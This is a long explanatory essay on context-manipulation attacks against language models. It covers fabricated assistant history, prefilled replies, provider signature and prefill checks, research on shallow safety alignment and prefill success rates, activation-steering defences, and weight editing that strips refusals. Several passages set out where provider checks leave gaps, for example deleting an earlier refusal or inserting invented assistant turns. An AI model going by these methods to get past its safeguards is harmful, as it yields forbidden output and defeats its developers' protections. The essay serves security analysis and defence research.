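Each tag covers everything before its block, so changing an early message invalidates every later block. The client can still add messages at the end without invalidating any blocks. If the provider also accepts assistant messages without a tag, the client can write anything in those.

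Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish their exact schemes. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the signature on a block as opaque and asks developers not to interpret it. OpenAI also calls its reasoning items opaque. The formula explains much of the behaviour these companies document, but their designs may differ.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check

Anthropic's version is called preserved thinking. Claude's reasoning reaches the developer as thinking blocks, which the developer's program sends back with later requests so that the model can build on them. The full reasoning is encrypted in each block's signature field, and the server decrypts it when the block comes back. A block may also contain a readable summary, which a different model writes. Newer models leave this part empty by default, and the server ignores anything a client writes there.

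Anthropic began checking what comes before each block on 1 September 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request that returns a block must include the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule applies to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, it applies to every account.

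According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the API records a mismatch for older accounts that use Fable 5.1 but does nothing about it unless the developer opts in. The guide exempts Mythos 5.1 from the check, but Anthropic's newer *Thinking* page lists Mythos 5.1 among the models that run the check.

By default, a mismatch makes the request fail with an error. The error message usually names what changed, such as the list of tools or the first message that differs, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*. Developers can instead have the API drop the mismatched block and every thinking block after it. The request then succeeds and the response lists the dropped blocks, but the model answers without that reasoning.

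Anthropic says the check is meant to stop distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs, especially its reasoning. It explains that encryption alone did not prevent this because users could alter earlier turns to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning in readable form. This is conversation manipulation, but the attacker wants the reasoning rather than a forbidden answer. Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because it sees the highest concentration of distillation there.

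On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, thinking blocks also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. In any other account, the API drops them without an error. Anthropic says this keeps a leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside it and makes it harder for distillers to move transcripts to new accounts after a ban. The provider has to check the account as well as the context, because a copied conversation is identical to the original and would pass a check of a tag over the context alone.

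OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-6.2, also as a safeguard against distillation. Its Responses API drops a reasoning item when the client has inserted or edited content before it, and gives the reason in a field of the response. The API also drops reasoning when the client switches to another model family or a less capable model, moves to another organisation, or changes the end-user identifier.

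Anthropic lists a removed turn among the edits that cause its error, but OpenAI's check allows some deletions. On GPT-6.2, deleting whole items without editing the rest does not by itself cause the API to drop later reasoning. A single tag over the entire earlier context would fail after any deletion, so OpenAI must be comparing something narrower. A client can therefore delete an earlier refusal, as the GRAF attack does, and still keep the reasoning that came after it.

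Google's *Thought signatures* describes a looser check. Gemini's signatures are encrypted representations of its reasoning, meant to keep that reasoning available over several steps. Gemini 3 requires them on function calls, the model's requests to run a tool. A request fails if the first function call in any step of the current turn lacks its signature. The current turn begins with the user's latest ordinary message, and the API does not validate anything earlier.

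Google also documents a way to skip validation for function calls that Gemini did not generate, such as those in a trace imported from another model. It strongly discourages this, but any developer can do it. Validation is therefore better at catching accidental mistakes than deliberate forgery.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.2 and later | Gemini 3 |
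| What the check protects | Thinking blocks | Reasoning items | Function calls in the current turn |
| What triggers it | Changing, reordering or removing anything before the block | Inserting or editing content before the item | Leaving out a required signature |
| What happens | An error, or dropped blocks if the developer prefers | Dropped reasoning | An error |
| Assistant text without a signature | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

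### Ordinary assistant text needs no signature

The last row of the table matters most for fabricated history. Anthropic's Messages API still allows "synthetic assistant messages". The sample response in the API reference comes from Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models with the new check. In an example from the Fable 5.1 migration guide, the client supplies a shop assistant's earlier reply as plain text, without a thinking block.

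Anthropic advises that a developer who gets the mismatch error can strip the thinking blocks, leave the rest of each turn in place and resend the request. The model will then read the edited history without its earlier reasoning.

In an example from OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the developer writes two assistant messages about a software fault and sends them to GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by a user's request for a fix. Google recommends returning the signatures on text, but its API accepts text without them.

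These checks have nothing to compare in a wholly invented history, because it contains no reasoning. They therefore do not block the Context Compliance Attack, though current models may resist it for other reasons. A client can also add a false assistant turn to the end of a genuine conversation. Anthropic tells developers to put a turn from another company's model at the end, where it leaves Claude's earlier thinking valid. An invented turn there would also leave that thinking valid.

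The checks do hinder an attacker who rewrites an early message in a long, genuine conversation, because the model loses the reasoning that came after that message. This may matter little to someone seeking forbidden output, since the missing reasoning could have included doubts about the request.

A provider could close the gap by requiring a tag on every assistant message, much as Russinovich and Salem proposed for commercial providers. But this would break uses that providers currently support, such as showing the model a sample answer or continuing a conversation that began with another company's model. Reasoning was easier to protect because developers already had no legitimate way to write it.

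Even then, the client would supply the results of its own tools. A tag can show that these results haven't changed since the client first sent them, but not that the tools returned them.

### Refusing a prefill

Some restrictions need neither a key nor a stored record, because the provider can reject a request on its structure alone. The most important example is the block on prefill. Anthropic explains that on models that allow prefill, a request can end with an assistant message, and the reply continues directly from that text. To block this, the API returns an error if the last message has the assistant role.

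According to Anthropic's *Thinking* page, Claude 4.6 and later models, along with Claude Mythos Preview, "reject a prefilled final assistant turn with a 400 error". They do so whether reasoning is on or off, while earlier models accept a prefill only when it is off. Neither this page nor the migration guide gives a reason for the change, though security is a plausible one. The migration guide recommends that developers who relied on prefill use instructions in the system prompt instead.

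Hosted Claude models that accept a prefill are becoming rare. Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, rejects prefills, and Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5, which accepted them, to retire on 30 November.

The restriction also applies to Claude on some other companies' platforms. A user named cormierjohn reported in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* that a request to Claude Opus 4.7 on Databricks, a data platform, failed with the explanation "The conversation must end with a user message." Kien Do, a developer at TrendAI Research, found that some providers still accept prefills and that both open- and closed-weight models were vulnerable to them, so the protection comes from the API, not the model.

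The rule applies only to the last message in the list. It allows the same assistant text when a user message follows it, as in a fabricated history.

Anthropic's newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos) also return an error when a request forces them to call a tool. On models that accept such requests, the reply starts with the tool call and skips the usual reasoning, so forcing a call is another way for the client to control how the reply begins. The migration guide doesn't explain this restriction either. Developers can still ask for a particular tool in their instructions, but the model decides whether to call it.

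### What the checks cost honest developers

Developers edit earlier turns for ordinary reasons. Long conversations fill the context, so many programs replace old turns with a summary, which is called compaction. Some agents insert a reminder for one turn and then remove it, or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic warns that all of these practices may now need adjustment, and expects compaction by the client to be the most common problem.

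The provider offers alternatives to editing the earlier text. Its servers can compact the conversation for developers, who can also add new instructions or tools partway through. Leaving the history unchanged also lets the API reuse work from earlier requests, which lowers costs and response times.

Letting the API drop reasoning has drawbacks, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives figures for them. Anthropic says it can significantly increase output tokens and calls it a stopgap. OpenAI warns that answers can get worse and that the model may use more tokens to repeat earlier work.

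Removing sensitive text from a history now also means deleting more of the model's reasoning. Anthropic tells developers who remove passwords, personal data or injected instructions to delete every thinking block after the first place the text appears. For injected instructions, this is probably good practice anyway, since the model may have repeated them in its later reasoning.

A program's users may run into the new errors before its developer does. Anthropic says the developer is probably testing with an older account, while users with new accounts will hit the check immediately. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, says that whether its customers encounter the check on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request. It advises them to add to a conversation without changing what is already there.

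The ban on prefills has also affected users who never tried to write one. *Bug*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, describes sessions in Google's Antigravity coding tool that ran normally for several turns and then crashed with the prefill error. The user lost 130 credits without getting any useful output, and suspected that the tool had built a history ending with an assistant message.

Signature checks can also fail when nobody has edited the conversation. On 23 January 2026, well before the new check, valid requests to Claude failed with an invalid signature error. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), customers could avoid the problem by not mixing traffic between Amazon's platform, Google's platform and Anthropic's own API. After the fix, some responses from the affected hours could still cause errors if a customer sent them to a different platform.

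### Why signing fails when the attacker runs the model

A signature on the conversation history is useful only if the party checking it wants to catch forgeries. A hosted provider keeps the signing key secret and checks signatures on its own servers, so a client who edits the history can't produce a valid new signature or skip the check.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model to get forbidden output would have to run the authentication check on themselves. They could delete the check from the software, or keep it and use the key to compute a valid tag for any text they like. Digital signatures use separate keys for signing and checking, so this person could not forge a signature if someone else held the signing key, but they could still delete the check.

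Checking a tag before passing the context c to the model doesn't change the probability h(c) of a forbidden result, which depends on the weights and c. A local operator can therefore produce the same set of contexts L as before. Server-side history and bans on prefill also fail, because the operator owns the server and decides which requests to accept.

A provider can protect conversations with an open-weight model as long as the attacker isn't the one running it. A company that offers Qwen on its website can use a secret key to sign the assistant messages it sends to visitors' browsers, then reject any that come back without a valid signature. Downloading Qwen doesn't give visitors that key. A check like this would have caught the forged assistant messages that Kaya and colleagues sent to website chatbots.

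Russinovich and Salem see only one full remedy for open models, a significant change in which "the model's input architecture is modified to accommodate cryptographic signatures". Their blog post does not describe a design. To work against a hostile operator, the check would have to be built into the model rather than the surrounding software, so that the model worked properly only when its history carried valid signatures.

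It is unclear who would sign a local model's replies. The model runs on the operator's machine, and if the signing key is also there, the operator can sign invented replies. If the developer keeps the key, every reply has to go to the developer's server, which must verify that the model produced it, perhaps by running the model again. The operator would then depend on a hosted service for every turn, which removes much of the point of downloading the model.

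The check would also be vulnerable. Verifying a signature requires an exact calculation in which a single wrong bit changes the answer, while training tends to produce approximate behaviour. A developer could perhaps build the calculation into the network by hand, but its result would still have to affect the rest of the computation. An operator who can edit the weights and activations can look for the point where it does and make every history count as valid. This might take skill, which could deter casual users, but once one person had done it, they could publish the altered weights for everyone else.

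The proposal also conflicts with the purpose of open weights. Under the strict definition from Michaelov and colleagues, an open-weight model comes with enough code to run it on arbitrary input. A model that could process only signed histories would not meet that definition, even if anyone could download its parameters.

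## Writing the beginning of the model's reply

With a fabricated history, the model still chooses the first word of its reply. With a prefill, someone else does. Let x be everything the model reads before the reply, and suppose someone fixes the first k tokens of the reply as ŷ₁, …, ŷ_k. The model then generates its first token at position k + 1, from the distribution

P(y_{k+1} | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷ_k),

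and carries on from there as usual. The request and the weights stay the same. The fixed tokens sit where the model's own output would sit, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

Developers have ordinary reasons to write the beginning of a model's reply. According to Do, they prefill the opening character of a data format so that the model returns data instead of conversation, or a short introductory phrase so that a translation starts without a preamble. Many developers can now use structured outputs instead, which hold the reply to a format they specify.

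Anyone who runs a model locally can write a prefill with very little code. Some hosted APIs also allow it, although Anthropic has removed it from newer Claude models. An outside attacker, such as the author of a web page, normally can't write a prefill, so prefill attacks mainly come from people who want forbidden output from a model they operate or rent.

### Why the first few tokens matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product of two factors:

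P(h | x) = P(h₁, …, h_k | x) · P(h_{k+1}, … | x, h₁, …, h_k).

Training can make harmful answers very rare by reducing only the chance that the model starts to comply. Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request once in 1,000 tries and, once it has started, gives a harmful answer nine times in ten. Someone who just asks will get a harmful answer about nine times in 10,000. Someone who prefills the reply with a compliant opening will get one nine times in ten, because the model has already been started on complying.

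Common training methods do little to teach the model more than this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and people don't naturally write examples that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model is rewarded or penalised for its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

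Qi and colleagues tested this on seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma models, using 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and GPT-4 as the judge. The safety-trained Llama 2 model began its reply with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96.1 per cent of the requests, and the safety-trained Gemma model began with a single refusal phrase on 96.7 per cent.

They then took base models, which had not had safety training, and started the models' replies with a refusal. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of requests without the added refusal, and to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent with it, depending on which of five refusal phrases they used. Gemma's rate fell from 85.4 per cent to between 1.0 and 14.1 per cent. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the model likely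 to start with a refusal phrase.

That shows the shortcut exists, but not that developers' training took it. For this, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base model at every position of a harmful answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

D_k = Σ_v P_trained(v | x, h_{<k}) · log [ P_trained(v | x, h_{<k}) / P_base(v | x, h_{<k}) ].

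The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and h_{<k} is the part of the harmful answer before position k. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model's predictions were close to those of the model without safety training.

Finally, they fixed the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the safety-trained Llama 2 continue.

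| Tokens fixed | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with a harmful result | 0% | 42% | 52% | 56% | 57% |

The first five tokens account for most of the rise, as the explanation predicts. But even with 40 tokens of a harmful answer in place, 43 per cent of attempts failed, so the training must have had some effect deeper in the reply, unless those attempts failed because the model continued the answer badly. The models were also small and dated from early 2024 or before. More recently, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a training method that suppressed unsafe text further into the reply also made models more resistant to prefills, which supports the explanation.

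Attackers who can't write a prefill can exploit the same weakness. Qi and colleagues point out that some attacks search for a string of characters to add to the request, usually aiming to make a compliant opening more likely. Others sample many replies under different settings until one starts without a refusal. A provider that rejects prefills therefore blocks the easiest way to get a compliant opening, but attackers can still try to get one through the request.

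### What a prefill changes inside the model

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that a prefill does not work by making a harmful request look harmless to the model. Kwon began the replies of four open-weight models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, with the same short affirmative opening and recorded how often they still refused. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals fell from 100 per cent to 3 per cent. They fell somewhat less on two larger models, from 98 to 24 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 15 per cent on Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters.

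A probe trained to tell harmful requests from benign ones gave the requests that the four small models answered an average harmfulness score of 0.91 to 0.98, about the same as when the models refused. Part of this result was guaranteed, because these models compute each position from that position and earlier ones, so text in the reply can't alter what they have already computed for the request. But the scores also show that the models had represented the requests as harmful and complied anyway.

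To find where in the reply refusal fails, Kwon next added the internal pattern associated with harmful requests back into the model's activations at chosen positions in the prefill and the 18 tokens after it. Adding it to the first half of this stretch brought refusals back to 42 per cent, as much as adding it to the whole stretch. Adding it to the second half at double strength gave only 6 per cent, and adding it only at the very start gave 9 per cent. The decision to refuse seems to depend on a run of several early tokens, not just the first.

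Some of the recovered refusals came from disruption alone. In a related test, the harm pattern restored refusal on 48 per cent of requests, but random changes of the same size restored it on 14 per cent.

Kwon's most useful comparison was with a base model. Like other transformers, it uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when computing later ones. When Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill, harmful content fell from 64 to 25 per cent. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64 per cent. Since this model had no safety training to bypass, most of the effect must come from its ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began, though Kwon found signs of a smaller effect specific to safety training. The same tendency makes prefill useful for setting a reply's format. Developers probably can't remove it without damaging the model, and would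 have to train in something strong enough to oppose it.

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) measured two internal signals token by token in four small open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B. One signal was tied to words of refusal and the other to words for harm. Both weakened over the course of the prefill. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level found with benign requests, while the harm signal remained above that level. Once the model began generating its own text, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

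This is compatible with Kwon's result, because Kwon's probe read the model's state at the end of the request, while Yang and colleagues tracked it into the reply. It also suggests that a longer prefill weakens the refusal more. However, Yang and colleagues turned off reasoning in the Qwen models, so their measurements don't cover a model that reasons about a request before answering.

### The FAR.AI study

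The broadest test of prefill on recent models comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, February 2026) covers 50 models from six families: Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 and 4, gpt-oss, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7. The main test set contained 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

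The researchers tested each model with 115 prefills per request, five variants of each of 23 strategies. Software generated all the prefills, mostly with the help of another language model, so an attacker would not have to write them by hand. None of the strategies depended on knowing how a particular model writes.

Two other models judged the replies. One rated from 0 to 5 how much a reply would help someone cause harm, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success. The other gave a yes-or-no verdict. In the main results, an attack counts as successful only when both judges classified it as a success. The judges read the request and the generated reply but not the prefill, so they could not mark a reply as harmful because of text the researchers had written.

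Let S(r, a) be 1 if any of the five variants of strategy a succeeded on request r, and 0 otherwise. With R as the set of requests, the study reports two rates:

best single strategy = max over a of (1/|R|) Σ_r S(r, a)

any strategy = (1/|R|) Σ_r max over a of S(r, a).

The first describes an attacker who chooses one strategy and uses it on every request, and the second describes an attacker who tries every strategy on each request. For example, if one strategy works on the first two of four requests and another works on the last three, the best single strategy scores 75 per cent and the two together score 100 per cent.

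For most of the large recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on at least 74 per cent of requests, the rate for GLM-4.7. The rate was over 90 per cent for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. With all strategies available, the rate approached 100 per cent for nearly all models. The exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, the reasoning version, where the best single strategy succeeded on about 32 per cent of requests and all strategies together on 75 per cent.

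Sending a request many times would produce some harmful replies even without prefill, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without it. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most consistently, so prefill made a large difference to them. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83 per cent of the requests. Repetition also easily produced harmful replies from most Llama 3 and 4 models. Their near-perfect scores under prefill reflect weak refusals more than the effect of prefill.

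Larger models were not generally safer. Within most families, the success rate with all strategies was similar at every size, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models it rose with size. Struppek and colleagues suggest that training data and alignment methods matter more than the number of parameters.

Across six large models, the best strategy averaged 74 per cent success, while a simple generic one averaged 20 per cent. Kwon's small models gave way almost completely to a short generic opening, so newer and larger models seem to have learned some resistance to the most obvious prefills. A tester who tried only those could wrongly conclude that a model was robust.

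### Models that reason before they answer

For models with a separate reasoning stage, Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, successful attacks typically produced the harmful material in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. The researchers still counted these attacks as successes because the reasoning contained organised instructions or working code.

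That is the right way to count for a local operator, who can read everything the model generates. It would overstate the danger on a hosted service that hides the reasoning and shows customers only the answer. The late refusals also fit Qi and colleagues' explanation, since the start of the final answer gives the model a second chance to refuse.

Prefilling the reasoning of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model succeeded on only 25 per cent of requests, even with all strategies combined. The model usually went on to explain why the request was not allowed, then refused. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, at least 99 per cent of requests succeeded on both sizes of gpt-oss. Much of the model's resistance therefore depends on reasoning before it answers. A host that let customers start the final answer but always ran the reasoning first would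 keep that protection, which a local operator can switch off. The newer Qwen3 models mostly still reasoned when the researchers tried to make them skip it.

Skipping the reasoning leaves the attacker with a less capable model. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96.2 per cent, but with empty reasoning and a prefill it lost between 10 and 54 percentage points under almost all strategies. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it lost 14.8 points on average. Qwen3-Next, which kept its reasoning, lost little or nothing under most strategies. The loss would matter to an attacker who needs help with a hard technical problem, though it may not matter to one who wants facts the model has memorised.

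The researchers studied how gpt-oss responds to borderline requests outside the test set, then wrote a prefill tailored to it without much refinement. This prefill succeeded on 92.2 per cent of requests, equal to the best general strategy, and gave longer answers. It also reduced the loss on MATH-500 to 4.8 points and on GPQA Diamond to 4.1. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill succeeded on 54.8 per cent of requests. When the researchers also cut the reasoning short, it succeeded on 83.8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for general strategies.

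### How far the results reach

The success rates measure how often two automated judges considered a reply helpful to someone planning harm. Struppek and colleagues checked some replies by hand and found that the judges had made a few errors in both directions, which did not seem to change the overall pattern. No experts checked whether the instructions would work, but the researchers expect most of them to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That reasoning is plausible for widely published facts but weaker for weapons, where the training data may be less reliable and a missing detail can make a procedure useless.

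Most of the requests were also general questions that needed little reasoning. The study did not test specialised problems, such as a particular step in making a substance, where a model could add most to what an attacker can already find. It shows that prefill gets past refusals, but not how much dangerous help an attacker would then receive.

Its success rates are also for a persistent attacker, since even the single-strategy figures allow five tries, but that is realistic for someone running the model privately. A few of the largest models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have changed their behaviour. Many local users would have to compress them too, though.

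The study covers models available by January 2026. Yang and colleagues tested some newer models and found that their own defence substantially reduced the success of prefills, so the attack evidently still worked on undefended small models. A local attacker can also edit the weights instead. Struppek and colleagues found that this was about as successful as prefilling when the attacker could use every prefill strategy.

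### What Anthropic reports about Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a long report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, distinguishes two kinds of prefill. In a partial-turn prefill, the technique described above, the model continues an unfinished message. In a full-turn prefill, which is a form of fabricated history, the tester inserts complete harmful messages in the model's voice earlier in the conversation. Anthropic calls the partial-turn kind more powerful.

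The published score covers only full-turn prefills. Another Claude model acted as an auditor and ran about 2,400 investigations of each model tested, covering many kinds of misbehaviour, and a model graded the transcripts. Opus 4.6 was slightly less susceptible to full-turn prefills than Opus 4.5. The score is averaged over investigations and combines how often the model misbehaved with how badly, so it can't be compared with FAR.AI's success rates.

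The auditor could still write partial turns, because they help get the model to describe itself. But Anthropic told the grading model not to count the resulting behaviour towards many of the scores, reasoning that nobody could misuse it through the public API.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, even though it resisted misuse better overall. This comparison probably also concerns full turns, since the API rejects partial ones for both models.

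Leaving partial turns out of the score is reasonable for a model that people can reach only through Anthropic's API or a platform with the same restriction. But it makes the score much less informative about what would happen if someone stole the weights, because the thief could write the beginning of every reply.

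## Defences trained into the weights, and what editing the weights does to them

A downloaded model comes without the filters, signature checks and bans on prefill that the provider runs on its own servers. The only defences it keeps are those trained into its weights. Developers can train a model to resist a manipulated context, but anyone who holds the weights can change them. To stop a local operator who wants forbidden output, a defence has to withstand both manipulated context and changes to the weights.

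### Training a model to refuse partway through a reply

Since ordinary safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a reply, Qi and colleagues proposed training models on replies that begin to comply and then refuse. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, include this training in a larger defence. They take a harmful request x that the original model refuses with the text y, place a compliant opening π at the start of the reply, and train the model to produce y anyway. Over N examples, the training minimises

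L = −(1/N) Σ log P(y | x, π).

Each training step draws a new opening from a pool of 86, so the model can't simply learn to resist one phrase, and the tests use openings from outside the pool.

On Qwen2.5-7B, this training lowered the average harm score after a prefill from 0.062 to 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brugere and colleagues also added it to ReFAT, an older defence that trains a model to refuse while its internal refusal signal is suppressed. This lowered ReFAT's score from 0.53 to 0.20, which was still worse than the undefended model's 0.10. The undefended model's low score suggests that these prefills were a mild test, like the generic ones in the FAR.AI study.

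Training aimed at other attacks protects unevenly against prefills. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a defence against attacks in the user's prompt and also tests it on prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. The average attack success rate across five models fell from 49.6 to 21.7 per cent, but the rate on Llama3-8B stayed above 83 per cent. The paper concludes that some models may need training aimed at prefills.

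*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes such training, using 23 prefills for each harmful request, and measures only the compliance that the prefill adds:

PAR = P(comply | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷ_k) − P(comply | x).

A model that complies with 10 per cent of direct requests and 60 per cent of prefilled ones scores 50 points. Subtracting the direct rate separates the effect of prefill from weak refusals in general. However, a model that complied with every direct request would score zero, so the score means little without the direct rate.

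### Restoring the refusal signal while the model runs

Another approach corrects the model's activations as it writes, without changing the weights. Kwon took the internal state a model has when it refuses and added it back during a prefill attack. This restored refusals on 74 per cent of requests that were not used to prepare the correction. A random change of the same size had no effect, and the correction worked only near the start of the reply.

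J-Anchor, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, is a defence based on this idea. It uses the refusal and harm signals that Yang and colleagues had tracked through the prefill. They use the Jacobian lens to find the directions in the activations that carry these signals. The lens estimates how a change in the middle of the network would affect the words the model tends to produce. The researchers score each signal by how many standard deviations it is above its average on harmless requests.

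J-Anchor takes its first reading at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The prefill comes later in the sequence, so it can't affect this reading. If both signals are low, J-Anchor does nothing. Otherwise it sets a target for each refusal direction i,

target_i = ρ · max(refusal_i, harm),

where ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. At each token of the prefill, it compares the current refusal score with the target and adds any shortfall to the activations. Suppose the first reading gives 1.5 for refusal and 2 for harm, and ρ is 3. The target is then 6, and if the refusal score drops to 0.5 during the prefill, J-Anchor adds 5.5 standard deviations. Once the model is writing its own text, J-Anchor steps in only when the score falls below its first reading, here 1.5.

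The table gives results for a short prefill and a 500-token prefill on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set. The last column covers 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Each cell shows the percentage without J-Anchor, then with it.

| Model | Harmful replies, short prefill | Harmful replies, 500-token prefill | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2 → 1.0 | 90.4 → 0.3 | 7.6 → 7.6 |
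| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7 → 0.0 | 92.3 → 0.0 | 12.0 → 16.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3 → 0.3 | 91.7 → 0.0 | 6.0 → 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7 → 3.8 | 90.7 → 11.5 | 4.0 → 5.6 |

J-Anchor has little effect on ordinary use of most of these models, but the measured effect depends on the judge model. On another set of safe prompts, Gemma's refusals rose from 22.7 to 26.7 per cent according to one judge model and from 3.0 to 11.7 per cent according to another. On two sets of 100 mathematics problems, no model solved more than three fewer with J-Anchor running.

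The researchers also pushed the activations in random directions. On three of the models, the short prefill still worked on 35 to 50 per cent of requests, so the refusal directions mattered. On Gemma, random pushes cut the attack's success rate to 0.3 per cent, nearly as low as J-Anchor did. The Gemma result is therefore poor evidence for the explanation, even though the defence worked.

J-Anchor runs at inference, in the software that serves the model, and does not change the weights, so a local operator who wants forbidden output can leave it out, as they could a filter. Yang and colleagues did not test J-Anchor against an attacker who knows about it and designs a prefill to get around it.

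J-Anchor is more useful to a company that hosts an open-weight model and lets customers write prefills. Those customers control part of the context but not the serving software, so they can't switch J-Anchor off. The company could keep offering prefill for purposes such as data formatting, which Anthropic's ban on prefill rules out.

### Changing the weights instead of the context

A local attacker doesn't need to manipulate the conversation, because they can change the model's weights instead. They can train the model further on examples of compliance (fine-tuning) or edit refusal out of the weights directly (abliteration). Abliteration needs no further training and relies on the finding that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. After either change, the attacker can ask for forbidden output in plain words.

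Struppek and colleagues compared prefill with this kind of editing on three models. They sent each of their 179 harmful requests five times to edited versions of the models, without a prefill, and counted a request as a success if any of the five replies was harmful. The last column shows how often GPT-5.2, judging clarity, completeness and depth, preferred the edited model's answer to the best answer obtained by prefilling the original model.

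| Model | Edited model complied | Edited model's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 85.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.3% | 13.1% |

Prefill reached roughly the same rates with every strategy available, but that allowed 115 tries per request, while the edited models had five.

The preferred answers came from prefill on gpt-oss and from editing on both Qwen models. Tailoring the prefill to Qwen3-Next Thinking raised prefill's win rate on that model from about 8 to 28.5 per cent. The researchers call this comparison preliminary. They chose the most helpful reply to each request before comparing, which probably favoured prefill because it had many more replies to choose from. They did not ask GPT-5.2 whether the instructions would work.

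An attacker would therefore get similar compliance by prefilling the response or by editing the weights, and which works better depends on the model. If a developer trained one of these models to withstand every prefill, an attacker could still edit its weights.

### Training against changes to the weights

Tamper-resistant training tries to make safety survive such changes. One well-known method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. If θ stands for the weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack A, TAR minimises the average of

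harm(A(θ)) + cost to ordinary ability

over many attacks. A different method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, by arranging the weights so that training towards harmful answers also damages the model's general ability. The designers of both methods had fine-tuning attackers in mind.

Independent testers have found these defences much weaker than their designers reported. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning, but that the most any defence has withstood in outside testing is several hundred steps. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, states that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which is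 training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters in nine ways, most of them forms of fine-tuning, and searched for each attack's best settings on each model. They counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. On every model, including five with added defences, the strongest attack produced a harm score above 0.74 out of 1.

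TAR reduced the worst score on Llama 3 8B by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would release a model with that much loss of ability for such a small gain in protection.

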